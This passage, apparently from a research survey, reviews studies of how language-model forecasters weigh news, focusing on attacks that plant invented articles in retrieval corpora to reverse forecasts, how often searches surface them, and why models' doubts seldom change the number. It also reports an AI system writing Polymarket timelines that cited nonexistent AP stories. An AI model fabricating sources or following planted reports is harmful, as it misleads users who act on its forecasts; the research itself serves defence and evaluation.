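Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, studied what goes wrong when larger models read the news. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 Yes or No questions from prediction platforms, 25 in each of six subjects. The models answered first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question's creation date. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

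| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall, news made almost no difference. The models answered 64% of questions correctly without it and 62% with it. Only GPT-5 improved, from 94 correct answers to 99, while the other three models got three to six fewer right. With 25 questions per subject, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

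The study's Brier scores are harder to use. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. The most likely explanation is that the scoring sometimes used a model's confidence in No as its probability of Yes.

Karkar and Chopra describe three kinds of mistake, each with an example in which adding news changed a model's answer from right to wrong.

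One question was whether US tariffs on China would go above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered No with 0.85 confidence, citing precedent and the obstacles to such a policy. After reading headlines from April and May that called a rise to 150% "likely", it answered Yes with 0.65 confidence. The tariffs did not rise that far. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting.

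Those headlines moved the model's odds on Yes from about 0.18 to 1.86, so by Bayes' rule it treated them as more than ten times as likely to appear if the rise was coming as if it wasn't. That ratio looks far too high, because reporters often describe a policy as likely when it never happens. In the merger example, suppose the article reported only that a clearance was expected, and that such articles appear in 90% of cases with a clearance and 30% of cases without one. The forecast should rise from 0.115 to 0.14. A rumour can have a high $f$ even if nobody is lying.

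Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. The model first gave this a probability of 0.34, because the index was near 6,000, a level it had struggled to pass, and few trading days remained. After reading about record highs and analysts raising their targets, the model answered Yes at 0.54, but the correct answer was No. The study calls this recency bias, meaning the latest headlines outweigh longer-run patterns. The news multiplied the odds by a little over two, much less than in the tariff case. One wrong forecast at 0.54 isn't much evidence of bias, because well-calibrated forecasts of 0.54 should be wrong nearly half the time.

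The last mistake was about the relevance of the articles, not how far to trust them. Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, the model first took MATS to be an academic program that had opened applications in earlier Marches, and correctly answered Yes. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, so the model took that to be the subject and switched to No. Even if every article was accurate, the $g/f$ of each should have been 1, because none of them concerned the question.

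The study does not report how often each mistake occurred, and its examples were selected to show cases in which news did harm. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs by advanced agents on 30 live Polymarket questions and also found agents overstating evidence and changing probabilities without enough support. Runs with these errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them, so forecasting scores alone may not reveal that a model gives reports the wrong weight.

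### Whether the source changes the weight

A model that followed Bayes' rule would change its answer probabilities less when the source is less reliable. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested whether models do this by adding a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice exam questions, with a friend or a dog sometimes replacing the professor. They ran three small reasoning models hundreds of times on each of 800 question-and-answer pairs to measure how the hint changed the odds of the suggested answer.

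The models behaved like Bayesians in one respect. A hint added about the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer whether the model had given that answer a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, just as Bayes' rule adds a fixed amount, $\log(g/f)$, whatever the starting point. The professor's hints had more effect than the others, but a friend's and a dog's had nearly the same effect.

The size of the shift was wrong when Guo and colleagues stated how accurate the source was. With four options, a source that is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random has

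$$\frac{g}{f} = \frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r = 0.25$ this is 1, so the hint carries no information and the model should ignore it. At $r = 0$ the hint rules its answer out. Qwen and Gemma, the two models in this test, still moved substantially toward the suggested answer in both cases. A hint that the answer was *not* X lowered the odds of X, so they could use negative information when the prompt stated it outright. But they failed to work out from a stated accuracy that the hint was worthless.

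These models have only two or three billion parameters, and exam hints differ from news reports. Jhang tested a wider range of models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday inferences. In one example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain, until we learn that there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Each model gave the probability of a conclusion before and after reading one more sentence, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The added sentence moved the probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average across the 15 model setups. Attributing the sentence to an unnamed person reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 setups and made no clear difference in the other two.

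So most of these models discount hearsay, but only a little. That may be about right for remarks like these, since people rarely lie about a local festival. Jhang doesn't say how far the forecasts should have moved, because the data include only the correct direction.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared the size of a model's updates with an ideal Bayesian's. The model answered a question and then received advice of a known accuracy. Its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the ideal when the advice contradicted its answer, and about 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. These figures come from cases in which the model could not see its earlier answer, because seeing it made the model more likely to keep it. Models that were confident at the start lost proportionally less confidence. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting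 Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that expert forecasters make small, frequent updates, while language models in preliminary tests changed their forecasts more when they read articles opposing them.

A program can do the arithmetic if the model estimates $g$ and $f$, and Murphy tested a version of this on 80 questions. For each batch of search results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical they would be if it weren't. A program turned the two ratings into a ratio and used it to update the forecast, multiplying or dividing the odds by at most 21. The best variant had a Brier score equivalent to about 0.117, which was better than the starting estimate (0.136) but worse than the 0.088 the same agent scored when it stated a new probability after reading. Asking the model for the ratio directly did worse, giving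 exaggerated values that often pointed the wrong way.

Murphy also had to shrink the ratios to get the best results, to between 5% and 35% of their size on the logarithmic scale for most variants, and for one variant it was best to ignore them entirely. Some shrinking makes sense, because successive searches return overlapping stories and multiplying their ratios counts the same evidence repeatedly. Bayes' rule is therefore a good standard for judging a model's updates, but using it to compute them works poorly with these likelihood estimates.

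### Why both errors appear

The findings of too little and too much movement come from different conditions, and some of the conflict disappears when we compare those conditions.

EvolveCast used titles and headlines that the researchers found through people's comments. Much of this text may have said little about whether the event would happen, and a small move is the right response to a headline like that. The articles that moved forecasts a lot usually named a candidate answer or reported a step toward one. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments on 2026 models, placing a genuine article that the system hadn't retrieved first in the context changed 22% of decisions on stocks and 17% on prediction markets. It moved the median stock forecast by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for an invented article written for the question. So these models don't change their forecasts sharply in response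 to every new document.

Some of the conflict may come from models drifting toward 0.5 when they read several articles with arguments on both sides. The same drift would make a model look too cautious on an event that traders put at 0.95, as in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, and too ready to predict that events will happen on questions where only 15% of them do, as in Lu and Zhang's study. To test this, researchers would need to give one model similar news on questions with very high and very low market prices.

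How far a model moves its forecast also depends on whether it can see its own earlier estimate. In the study of advice, the model stuck too closely to its earlier answer when it could see it, and overreacted to opposition when it couldn't. Agents in *FutureSim* also stuck too closely to their starting forecasts. In the basic forecasting pipeline, the model reads the articles before it writes down any estimate, so, like the model that overreacted, it has no earlier estimate to see.

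Small models followed a hint despite its stated accuracy of zero, and an unnamed speaker's claim counted for nearly as much as a plain fact. Neither the pull toward the middle nor the order of reading explains these results. In those tests, the weight of a text depended much more on what it claimed than on how easily it could have appeared if the claim were false. This causes little error for most genuine news, because $f$ is low anyway. It matters more for invented articles, whose writers can make the claim bear on the question as directly as they like.

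## What happens when the retrieved article is invented

A planted article is an invented news report that someone publishes so that forecasting systems will retrieve it. If the question is whether two companies will merge, the article might report that the regulator has approved the deal when it is still under review. The article changes the forecast only if the system's search finds it and the model relies on it. Most experiments skip the search and put the article directly in the context, so they test only how the model responds after reading it.

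### One invented article among five passages

Zhang and Stadie ran the largest of these tests on recent models. They used 183 stock questions, such as how far a company's share price would move over the next five days, and 308 yes-or-no prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi. They built archives of genuine news from the two weeks before each forecast date, and for each question they chose in advance which way the invented article would push the forecast. The model then forecast once from five genuine passages, and once from the invented article followed by four genuine passages.

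Their main measure is the reversal rate, which covers only the forecasts that opposed the article to begin with:

$$\text{reversal rate} = \Pr[\,\text{on the article's side with it} \mid \text{on the other side without it}\,]$$

The two sides are a rise and a fall on a stock question, and above and below 0.5 on a market question. A genuine article used as a control isn't chosen to favor either side, so that comparison includes every decision that changed, in either direction.

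| | Stock questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing forecasts reversed with the invented article | 82% | 74% |
| Opposing forecasts reversed without it | 17% | 5% |
| All decisions changed by the invented article | 64% | 52% |
| All decisions changed by a genuine article in the same place | 22% | 17% |

The second row shows how often forecasts change sides by chance. The stock figure comes from running the same system again without the invented article, and the market figure comes from runs in which the article was in the archive but the search missed it. Chance matters more for stocks because many of those forecasts were close to zero, where a small random change turns a predicted rise into a fall. This could make the 82% overstate the article's effect, but one article still reversed about 76% of forecasts on the 83 stock questions where the model's original forecast opposed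 the article and was large enough to act on.

Zhang and Stadie conclude from the last two rows that the invented claim causes most of the effect, and that simply adding a new document causes about a third of it. But the system's search had passed over the genuine articles, so they were probably less relevant to the question. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model would follow an invented report more readily than a true report of an equally important event. A fairer control would use real events as decisive as the invented ones.

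A high reversal rate also doesn't prove that the models reasoned badly. In the merger example, one article would raise a careful reader's estimate from 0.115 to 0.81 if the reader thought false reports were very rare. That counts as a reversal, but a reader who thought them more common would only reach 0.46, which is too low to count. The models had no way of knowing that the experimenters had invented the article, so the rate measures how much damage a false report can do, whether or not trusting it was reasonable.

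### Where the article had less effect

The invented article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on political questions and 83% on economic ones, but only 51% on sports. Zhang and Stadie don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that sports news usually bears on the result indirectly. A star player's injury makes defeat more likely, but the team can still win, whereas a party's decision to drop a candidate may almost settle an election question. Models also know a good deal about how strong teams are, which they may weigh against the report.

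The effect also weakened over longer forecast periods. Zhang and Stadie asked whether the share prices of 37 companies would be higher after 7 days and after 30 days. One article reversed 72% of the 7-day forecasts that opposed it and 54% of the 30-day ones. Some of this decline makes sense, since other events have more time to affect the price over a month. Lu and Zhang found a similar pattern with small models. Five invented articles flipped 72% of forecasts on Polymarket questions but 53% on Metaculus questions, which tend to run longer and have more detailed resolution criteria.

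Reversal rates varied across models on stocks but hardly at all on market questions. On stocks, the rate was 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 87% for GPT-5.6 and 97% for Grok 4.20. On market questions, it was between 73% and 77% for the four models Zhang and Stadie tested, which were all of these except Claude. Grok's unusually high rate on stocks therefore doesn't seem to reflect a general tendency to accept the news.

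### Smaller models and more articles

Lu and Zhang tested how the effect grows with the number of invented articles. They used the 500 resolved ForecastBench questions described earlier and three forecasters built on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added invented articles to a corpus of 17.4 million real ones and relied on the search to retrieve them. A forecast was eligible to flip if it started on the opposite side of 0.5 from the one the articles supported.

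With the basic Qwen forecaster and articles that supported Yes, one article flipped 56% of eligible forecasts, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74%, and ten flipped 89%. The average probability over all questions rose by 0.13 with one article and by 0.27 with ten. One article therefore produced about half the rise that ten did, so seeing only one invented report instead of several gives a forecaster little protection.

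Across the three forecasters, five one-sided articles flipped 69% to 77% of eligible forecasts when they supported Yes or opposed the original forecast, and 62% to 65% when they supported No. Some forecasts would have flipped anyway. Rerunning the basic forecaster with different random choices flipped 12%, and adding five articles meant to be balanced flipped 17% to 32%, depending on the forecaster and the direction. The one-sided articles flipped a share 41 to 54 percentage points higher than the balanced ones did. Because the balanced articles pushed forecasts toward Yes, this comparison probably understates the effect of articles supporting Yes and overstates the effect of those supporting No.

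Some of the changes were absurdly large. One question asked whether the football club Nice would win the French league in 2025–26. Traders put the chance at about 1%. The model gave a probability of 0.25 without the invented articles and 0.85 with them. On whether China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by the end of June, the model went from 0.15 to 0.85, while the market price was again 1%. The articles could also lower the model's probability. It correctly gave a probability of 0.95 that the director Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*, then 0.15 after reading articles that pointed to No.

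The Nice example fits poorly with the idea that a forecaster has no knowledge to weigh against the news. A model can't remember who won a season that hasn't finished, but it can know from training which clubs usually win the French league. This small model's estimate of 0.25 before reading any invented articles suggests that it either lacked that knowledge or wasn't using it.

The version of Qwen that kept fewer articles and paid more attention to base rates had the better Brier score on genuine news, but it was no harder to mislead. Five invented articles supporting Yes flipped 77% of its forecasts, compared with 74% for the basic version. It kept at most five articles per question, and on average 3.7 of them were invented. The basic version kept up to ten, of which 4.1 on average were invented, so genuine reports made up a larger share of its context.

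Sarfati and colleagues ran a simpler test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the model trained to forecast from archived news. They added one misleading article to the prompt for each of 489 questions, and another model judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited it. The forecaster adopted the misleading evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%, and discussed but resisted it on 14.7%. The test had no neutral article for comparison, and removing a single genuine article could move this model's forecasts. The 81.2% probably includes some cases where any added article would have moved the forecast, but a resistance rate of about 15% is still low.

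### Whether the search finds the article

In practice, an invented article reaches the model only if the search retrieves it from among genuine news articles. Zhang and Stadie measured how often this happens by adding an invented article to the archive and letting each system search as usual. They call the share of runs in which the article reached the model its "exposure".

Exposure was low for simple systems that make one forecast from a few passages. On stock questions, four of them found the article in 2% to 4% of runs. A fifth, which matches keywords as well as meaning, found it in 15%, or 17% on the smaller set of questions used to compare it with two larger systems. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately, and at least one found the article in 88% of cases. A system from xAI averages eight runs that can each search several times, and at least one run found the article in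 90% of cases. Systems are built this way because many searches with different wording find articles that a single search misses.

The table shows the results when each system did its own searching. "Found" is the share of runs in which the search returned the article. "Reversed" is the share of all opposing forecasts that moved to the article's side, including those that would have moved anyway.

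| Questions | Hybrid single search: found | Reversed | AIA Forecaster: found | Reversed | Grok system: found | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

For a single search, the overall rate follows closely from the separate measurements. Let $E$ be exposure, $r$ the reversal rate once the article is in the context, and $b$ the rate at which forecasts change sides without it. Then the overall rate should be about

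$$R \approx E\,r + (1-E)\,b$$

On politics this gives 0.33 × 0.88 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 32%, and the observed rate was 31%. On stocks, $r$ was 0.76 for the hybrid search and $b$ was 0.20, which gives about 30%, and the observed rate was 33%. More than half of the predicted 30% is chance, because the search usually missed the article.

The same calculation gives too high a figure for the AIA Forecaster on stocks. When the article was forced into every agent's first search results, the system reversed 54% of opposing forecasts. It found the article on its own 88% of the time, so we would expect a reversal rate of at least 48% without forcing, but the observed rate was 33%. This is probably because the 88% counts any run in which at least one of the ten agents found the article, and the others may never have seen it. The exposure rate in a system like this can therefore be much higher than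 the share of the reasoning that the article affected.

Reading more genuine news also reduced the article's effect. With the same three models, one invented article reversed 80% of opposing stock forecasts in the simple systems, 54% in the AIA Forecaster and 60% in the Grok system. The article was one of about 22 passages in the two larger systems and one of five in the simple ones. Averaging over the agents added little protection. With Grok 4.20 as the model, the extra reading hardly helped, and the rates were 97%, 96% and 93%.

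In one case, seven of the Grok system's eight runs predicted that Disney's share price would rise over five days, and the average prediction was a 1.4% rise. After the system found an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine, seven of the eight runs predicted a fall, and the average prediction was a 2.4% fall.

These exposure figures come from small archives. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the two large systems from published descriptions and let them search archives of about 2,900 to 4,500 passages of genuine news. Ten agents, each making up to six searches that return five passages, could read 300 passages, or 7% to 10% of the archive if none overlap. An invented article on the open web would compete with far more text, and the companies' own search tools may rank it differently. Zhang and Stadie put no invented articles on the live web because that would have meant publishing false financial news,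 so the exposure of the systems people actually use is unknown.

A bigger archive doesn't necessarily keep the invented article out, though. Each search in the corpus that Lu and Zhang used covered sixty days of news, or about two million articles if the corpus were spread evenly over its sixteen months, and still returned 84% of the invented articles. When it returned none of them, the forecast didn't change. The amount of genuine news on the exact question seems to matter more. On questions about whether a price would pass some level, the hybrid search of Zhang and Stadie found the invented article only 5% of the time, because many real price reports ranked above it. In the few cases where it was placed in the context anyway, it reversed 88% of opposing forecasts.

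A user can also bring an invented page into the context. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2025), a benchmark of live forecasting questions, tested this in July 2025 on four commercial "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a report. Zeng and colleagues put up fake web pages that supported unlikely outcomes in five events, including the 2026 NBA championship, an election in New York and a ceasefire. Search engines were unlikely to list such new pages, so each question included a link to the page, described it as breaking news and asked the agent to find more sources. The agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba were misled all five times, even though they retrieved other pages. Google's agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, was never misled and refused to cite the page. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Google may have better data on which sites are credible. Five cases can't establish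 a rate, and an agent has more reason to trust a link that a user vouches for than one it finds by searching. But unlike the systems with frozen archives, these agents could check the claims against the open web.

Searching widely also makes models more likely to retrieve invented content in tasks other than forecasting. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that deep-research agents use the same user-editable pages for many different questions, so a change to one page can affect many reports.

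### Why average accuracy hardly changes

On stocks, Zhang and Stadie found that an attack caused almost no change in how often the model predicted the right direction. A company that relies on worsening forecasts to reveal an attack might therefore miss one.

| Stock questions | Right without the article | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| The 87 where the article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
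| The 96 where it pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

The small overall improvement is within the range of chance, and it combines two large changes that cancel out. The people who chose the article's direction couldn't know how the share price would move, so they were right about half the time, and the model was right or wrong along with them.

The arithmetic is simple. Let $h$ be the share of articles that point the right way and $c$ the share of forecasts that end up on the article's side. The forecaster is right if it follows a right article or opposes a wrong one, so

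$$\text{accuracy} = c\,h + (1-c)(1-h)$$

The last two rows of the table both imply that $c$ was about 0.85, since the model was right 86% of the time when the article was right and wrong 85% of the time when the article was wrong. With $h$ at 96/183, or 0.52, accuracy is about 52%, as observed. If $h$ were exactly one half, accuracy would be 50% whatever the value of $c$. A forecaster that followed every invented article would then have the same average accuracy as one that ignored them all and guessed.

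That condition held here, because the model was right 48% of the time without the article. On questions where a forecaster does much better than a coin toss, invented articles that are right half the time would noticeably lower its accuracy. The same cancellation appeared on the ForecastBench stock questions, where overall accuracy went from 55% to 56%. Accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the article was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% when it was right.

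Forecasts on yes-or-no questions behave differently. In Lu and Zhang's tests, only 15% of the questions resolved Yes. Invented articles supporting Yes worsened the Brier score of their better Qwen forecaster from 0.184 to 0.432, far worse than answering 0.5 every time. Invented articles supporting No improved it slightly, to 0.177. They improved the basic forecaster more, from 0.250 to 0.217, because they corrected its habit of expecting too many events to happen. Judged by the average score alone, the news supply would therefore have seemed to improve.

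Average accuracy therefore doesn't show the harm to an individual user. Suppose a trader holds Yes contracts on the merger and plants the report of a clearance. A user who relies on the system for this one question buys at the wrong price, and the system's good record on hundreds of other questions doesn't help them. Over many questions, a user whose forecaster follows planted articles is in effect making the planter's bets, so their results depend on how good the planter's guesses are.

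### Invented news without an attacker

All of the articles so far came from researchers who wanted to mislead a model. False reports can also arise without anyone trying to do that, as CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) shows. For this investigation, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined the news timelines that an AI system writes for Polymarket's own pages. The center downloaded every timeline for the 152 markets that had one and at least $1 million at stake, more than 65,000 entries in total.

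Many entries cited news stories that don't exist. The center sent the Associated Press 353 web addresses that the timelines had presented as AP stories, and the agency confirmed that none of them were real. One entry falsely reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president in 2028. Another, six weeks later, reported that a shortage of campaign funds had cut her market price by 40%. Other entries reported that Pete Buttigieg had withdrawn from the race and that Josh Shapiro had lost his re-election bid in July 2025, then won it that September.

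In May 2026 the Polymarket timeline on a possible agreement between the United States and Iran included a false entry that the *Financial Times* had reported a deal. The newspaper's article said only that the two sides were getting closer, and quoted President Trump putting the odds at even. The entry linked to a site in a pro-Russian network that had turned this cautious report into a completed deal. CJR counted over a thousand citations of the network across Polymarket, dozens of them labelled as coming from outlets such as Reuters. The network aims to mislead its readers, but there is no sign that it was targeting this market or any forecasting system.

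The timelines are labeled experimental and AI-generated, and Polymarket says they play no part in how markets resolve. CJR also didn't test whether any forecasting system read them or changed its forecast. The investigation bears on $f$, the chance that a report appears when the event didn't happen. A forecaster that takes $f$ to be tiny assumes its news comes from people who rarely invent stories, but an AI wrote these timelines and often invented events, mostly about elections. One invented article also reversed more forecasts on political questions than on any other kind. The timelines pose a particular problem for a system that starts from the market price, because they attribute real price changes to events that never took place.

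### Are forecasters fully exposed?

The three commercial models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed a false sentence about trivia 98% to 99% of the time. If models deferred on forecasts because they had no stored answer, we would expect rates at least that high on questions about the future, but most are lower. When an invented article conflicted with its forecast, GPT-5.6, a later version of the GPT-5.5 in the trivia test, reversed 87% of its stock forecasts and 77% of its market forecasts. Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75% of its stock forecasts.

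The comparison is rough because the tests differ as well as the model versions. The context in the trivia test was a single sentence containing the wrong answer, and the model had only to repeat it. A forecaster had four genuine passages beside the invented one, and had to work out what the reported event implied for a number. The reversal rate also counts only forecasts that cross a line, so it includes a stock forecast that moves from a 0.1% fall to a 0.1% rise but leaves out a large move that stops short of the line. The model could have answered the trivia question correctly, whereas a forecaster that trusts a plausible report may be doing what it should. These differences push the rates in several directions, so the lower numbers don't prove that models resist invented news about the future better than false statements about the past. The differences do mean that nobody can cite the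 near-total rates on trivia as the rate for forecasting.

Some forecasters were much closer to fully exposed than others. The AIA and Grok systems came close, with the caveat about small archives. Their searches found the article on almost every political question, and their forecasts reversed 63% and 74% of the time, respectively. A simple system found the article on a third of the same questions and reversed its forecast 31% of the time. On sports questions, the AIA Forecaster reversed its forecast 31% of the time when the article was forced into its context.

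All of these forecasts concerned events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so no model had a stored answer. Reversal rates still ranged from 31% to 97% when the article was certain to be in the context. The missing answer can't explain that variation. The likely causes are how directly the reported event bears on the outcome, how much other news the model has read, and which model it is. The missing answer could still raise all of the rates, but none of these studies tested this by giving one model invented articles of the same length and quality about both events it remembers and events after its cutoff.

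## Why doubt about an article seldom changes the forecast

A model that can't check an article can still doubt it and give it less weight. This protects the forecast only if the model doubts invented articles more than genuine ones and if the doubt changes the number it reports. Experiments have found problems with both conditions.

### Telling invented news from real news

Zhang and Stadie tested whether models suspect the right articles when they don't have to make a forecast. They took 195 of the five-passage contexts from their attack, each with one invented article and four genuine passages, and showed each passage separately to four models. They gave each model the date, told it to judge the content and not the dates, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

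| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

A verdict of "fabricated" is therefore only weak evidence that an article is invented. The models gave this verdict only about 2.1 times as often to invented articles as to genuine ones. If one article in fifty is invented, the verdict raises the chance that a given article is invented from 2% to about 4%. In the merger example, the verdict should lower the forecast after the clearance article from 0.81 to 0.77 if false reports are very rare, and from 0.46 to 0.33 if they are more common. So a model that suspects an article and still mostly follows it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

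The verdicts are poor because a model has few grounds for judging news from after its cutoff. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gave a language model 800 false claims about eight events it knew nothing of, and asked it to name the basis for each verdict. The options were facts recalled from training, general knowledge, the claim's resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory, and no reliable basis. General knowledge is enough to reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. It doesn't help with a report that a regulator cleared a merger or fined a company, because regulators often do both. Genuine news from the same fortnight was just as new to the model, and much of it was also surprising, because journalists prefer to report surprising things.

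The models did much better when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated. They picked the right one in 94% of contexts, against 20% for a random guess. Their yes-or-no verdicts can't account for this. Suppose a model flags each genuine passage independently with probability $q = 0.457$, flags the invented one 98% of the time, and then guesses among the passages it has flagged. It would be right with probability

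$$0.98 \times \frac{1-(1-q)^5}{5q} \approx 0.41$$

The models are far better at ranking passages by how suspicious they look than at setting a threshold for suspicion. The invented article came first in these contexts, which may have helped the models pick it out if they saw the passages in that order. A real forecaster is also never told that one of its articles is invented. Most of its contexts contain no invented article, and in those the same instruction would make it pick out a genuine one.

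The signal seems to depend more on how the articles are written than on whether their claims are true. In another test, Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles so that it supported the attacker's side. When asked the same question about fabrication, three of the models rejected 35% of these altered articles, compared with 34% of genuine passages and nearly all of the wholly invented articles.

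Lu and Zhang found that a simple program could detect their invented articles by measuring perplexity, which is lower for text that is more predictable to a language model. Text from one language model tends to be predictable to others. The invented articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles caught every invented one. But when they made the generating model choose its words more randomly, the threshold caught only 31%, and the invented articles moved forecasts as much as before.

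### When models reject true news

Models also make the opposite error and reject real events that happened after their cutoff. In January 2026, an editor at *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after American forces had captured him, and ChatGPT replied that this hadn't happened. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that it blamed the confusion on things like "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity's chatbot also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's did not.

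*Wired* attributed the error to the knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the Tow Center blames the software that controls when ChatGPT searches.

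In that case the model had only a user's question to judge, not an article. Google's Gemini 3 was given articles in November 2025 and rejected them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was testing the model, which had learned from data through 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it called them fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model was offline at the time and accepted the date once it could reach current information.

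Other users saw similar doubts in the summaries of Gemini 3's reasoning that Google displays. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI news. Google's instructions to the model gave the correct date, but its reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as an imaginary model. One likely reason is that nearly everything in its training data about late 2025 was a prediction or a story.

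These doubts often had no effect on the answer. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the search results, which were dated 2026 and named JD Vance as vice president, suggested "alternate reality or satire". It still gave the right answer, Pete Hegseth. Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after such doubts.

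So here the model was right to ignore its own doubt, though the same habit would lead it to follow an invented article. Training it to act on such doubts would make it worse at answering questions about current events. These anecdotes, mostly about one model, don't show how often models reject true news. But Zhang and Stadie's models called 46% of genuine passages fabricated, which suggests that newer models still have the problem when asked to look for fakes.

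### The publisher's name

Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where an article comes from, which a reader might consider when they can't judge a report by its content. They gave the same invented articles three kinds of publisher label. Five articles supporting Yes raised the average forecast by 0.215 when the labels named major wire services, by 0.212 when they named obscure websites, and by 0.214 when they named the outlets that appeared most often in the archive.

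The label may not have reached the forecasting step, though. That step receives only the bullet points, and the prompt for writing them calls for details relevant to the question but doesn't mention the publisher. If the summaries left out the publisher, the forecasting step couldn't have taken it into account. A fairer test would put the publisher's name beside each bullet point. In the experiment with hints on exam questions, small models gave a professor's hint more weight than a friend's, so including the name might have some effect.

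The summaries may also have removed other clues. Lu and Zhang reproduce an invented article, labeled as from Reuters, which reports that the cryptocurrency company Tether has filed for bankruptcy. It quotes Jane Doe, an analyst at XYZ Investment Bank. A human editor would probably question those placeholder names. The five articles invented for the question of whether Tether would become insolvent raised the forecast probability from 0.15 to 0.95.

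A program can filter articles by publisher even if the model ignores the publisher. When Lu and Zhang kept only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers, invented articles from obscure sites had no effect. But someone planting an article can fill in the publisher label in their archive, and invented articles labeled with the names of approved outlets flipped 77% of eligible forecasts.

### Doubt in the written reasoning

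To measure doubt in the forecasts, Zhang and Stadie had a second model read the short rationale for every forecast made with an invented article in the context. The second model judged whether the forecast relied on the invented event and whether the rationale questioned that the event was real. Words like "unconfirmed" or "reportedly" counted as doubt, but a mention of ordinary market risks did not.

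The simple systems that search once gave the invented event as a reason for 95% of their forecasts and questioned it in 6% of their rationales. In the two larger systems, individual agents gave it as a reason for 77% to 80% of their forecasts and questioned it about as rarely. Three of these models had called at least 92% of such articles fabricated when asked directly.

The 6% probably understates how often the models had doubts. The prompt limited the rationale to two or three sentences and required a numeric answer, so a model could have had doubts that it left out. But an unstated doubt made little difference if the forecast still relied on the event.

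In the AIA Forecaster, only the supervisor looks at where the evidence comes from. In 29% of the attacked runs, it wrote that a single wire report was the only evidence for the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. A lack of other reports should lead a suspicious reader to lower the forecast, as in the merger example.

The supervisor could seldom use doubt about the article to change the forecast, because its own forecast replaces the average of the agents' forecasts only when its confidence is high. That happened in 10 of the 300 runs where the article was guaranteed to be in the context. In 180 runs where the system did its own searching, the supervisor overrode the average 15 times. In 11 of those, it moved the forecast toward the outcome the invented article suggested, after its own searches had found the article.

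Under this rule, doubt about the main piece of evidence usually leaves the forecast unchanged. The doubt makes the supervisor unsure of the right forecast, so its confidence is low and the agents' average stands, with the article's influence still in it. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events with a single source, which would need no extra calls to the model, but they haven't tested the idea. Such a rule would also weaken the response to genuine scoops, which begin with a single source too.

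### Two invented articles that disagree

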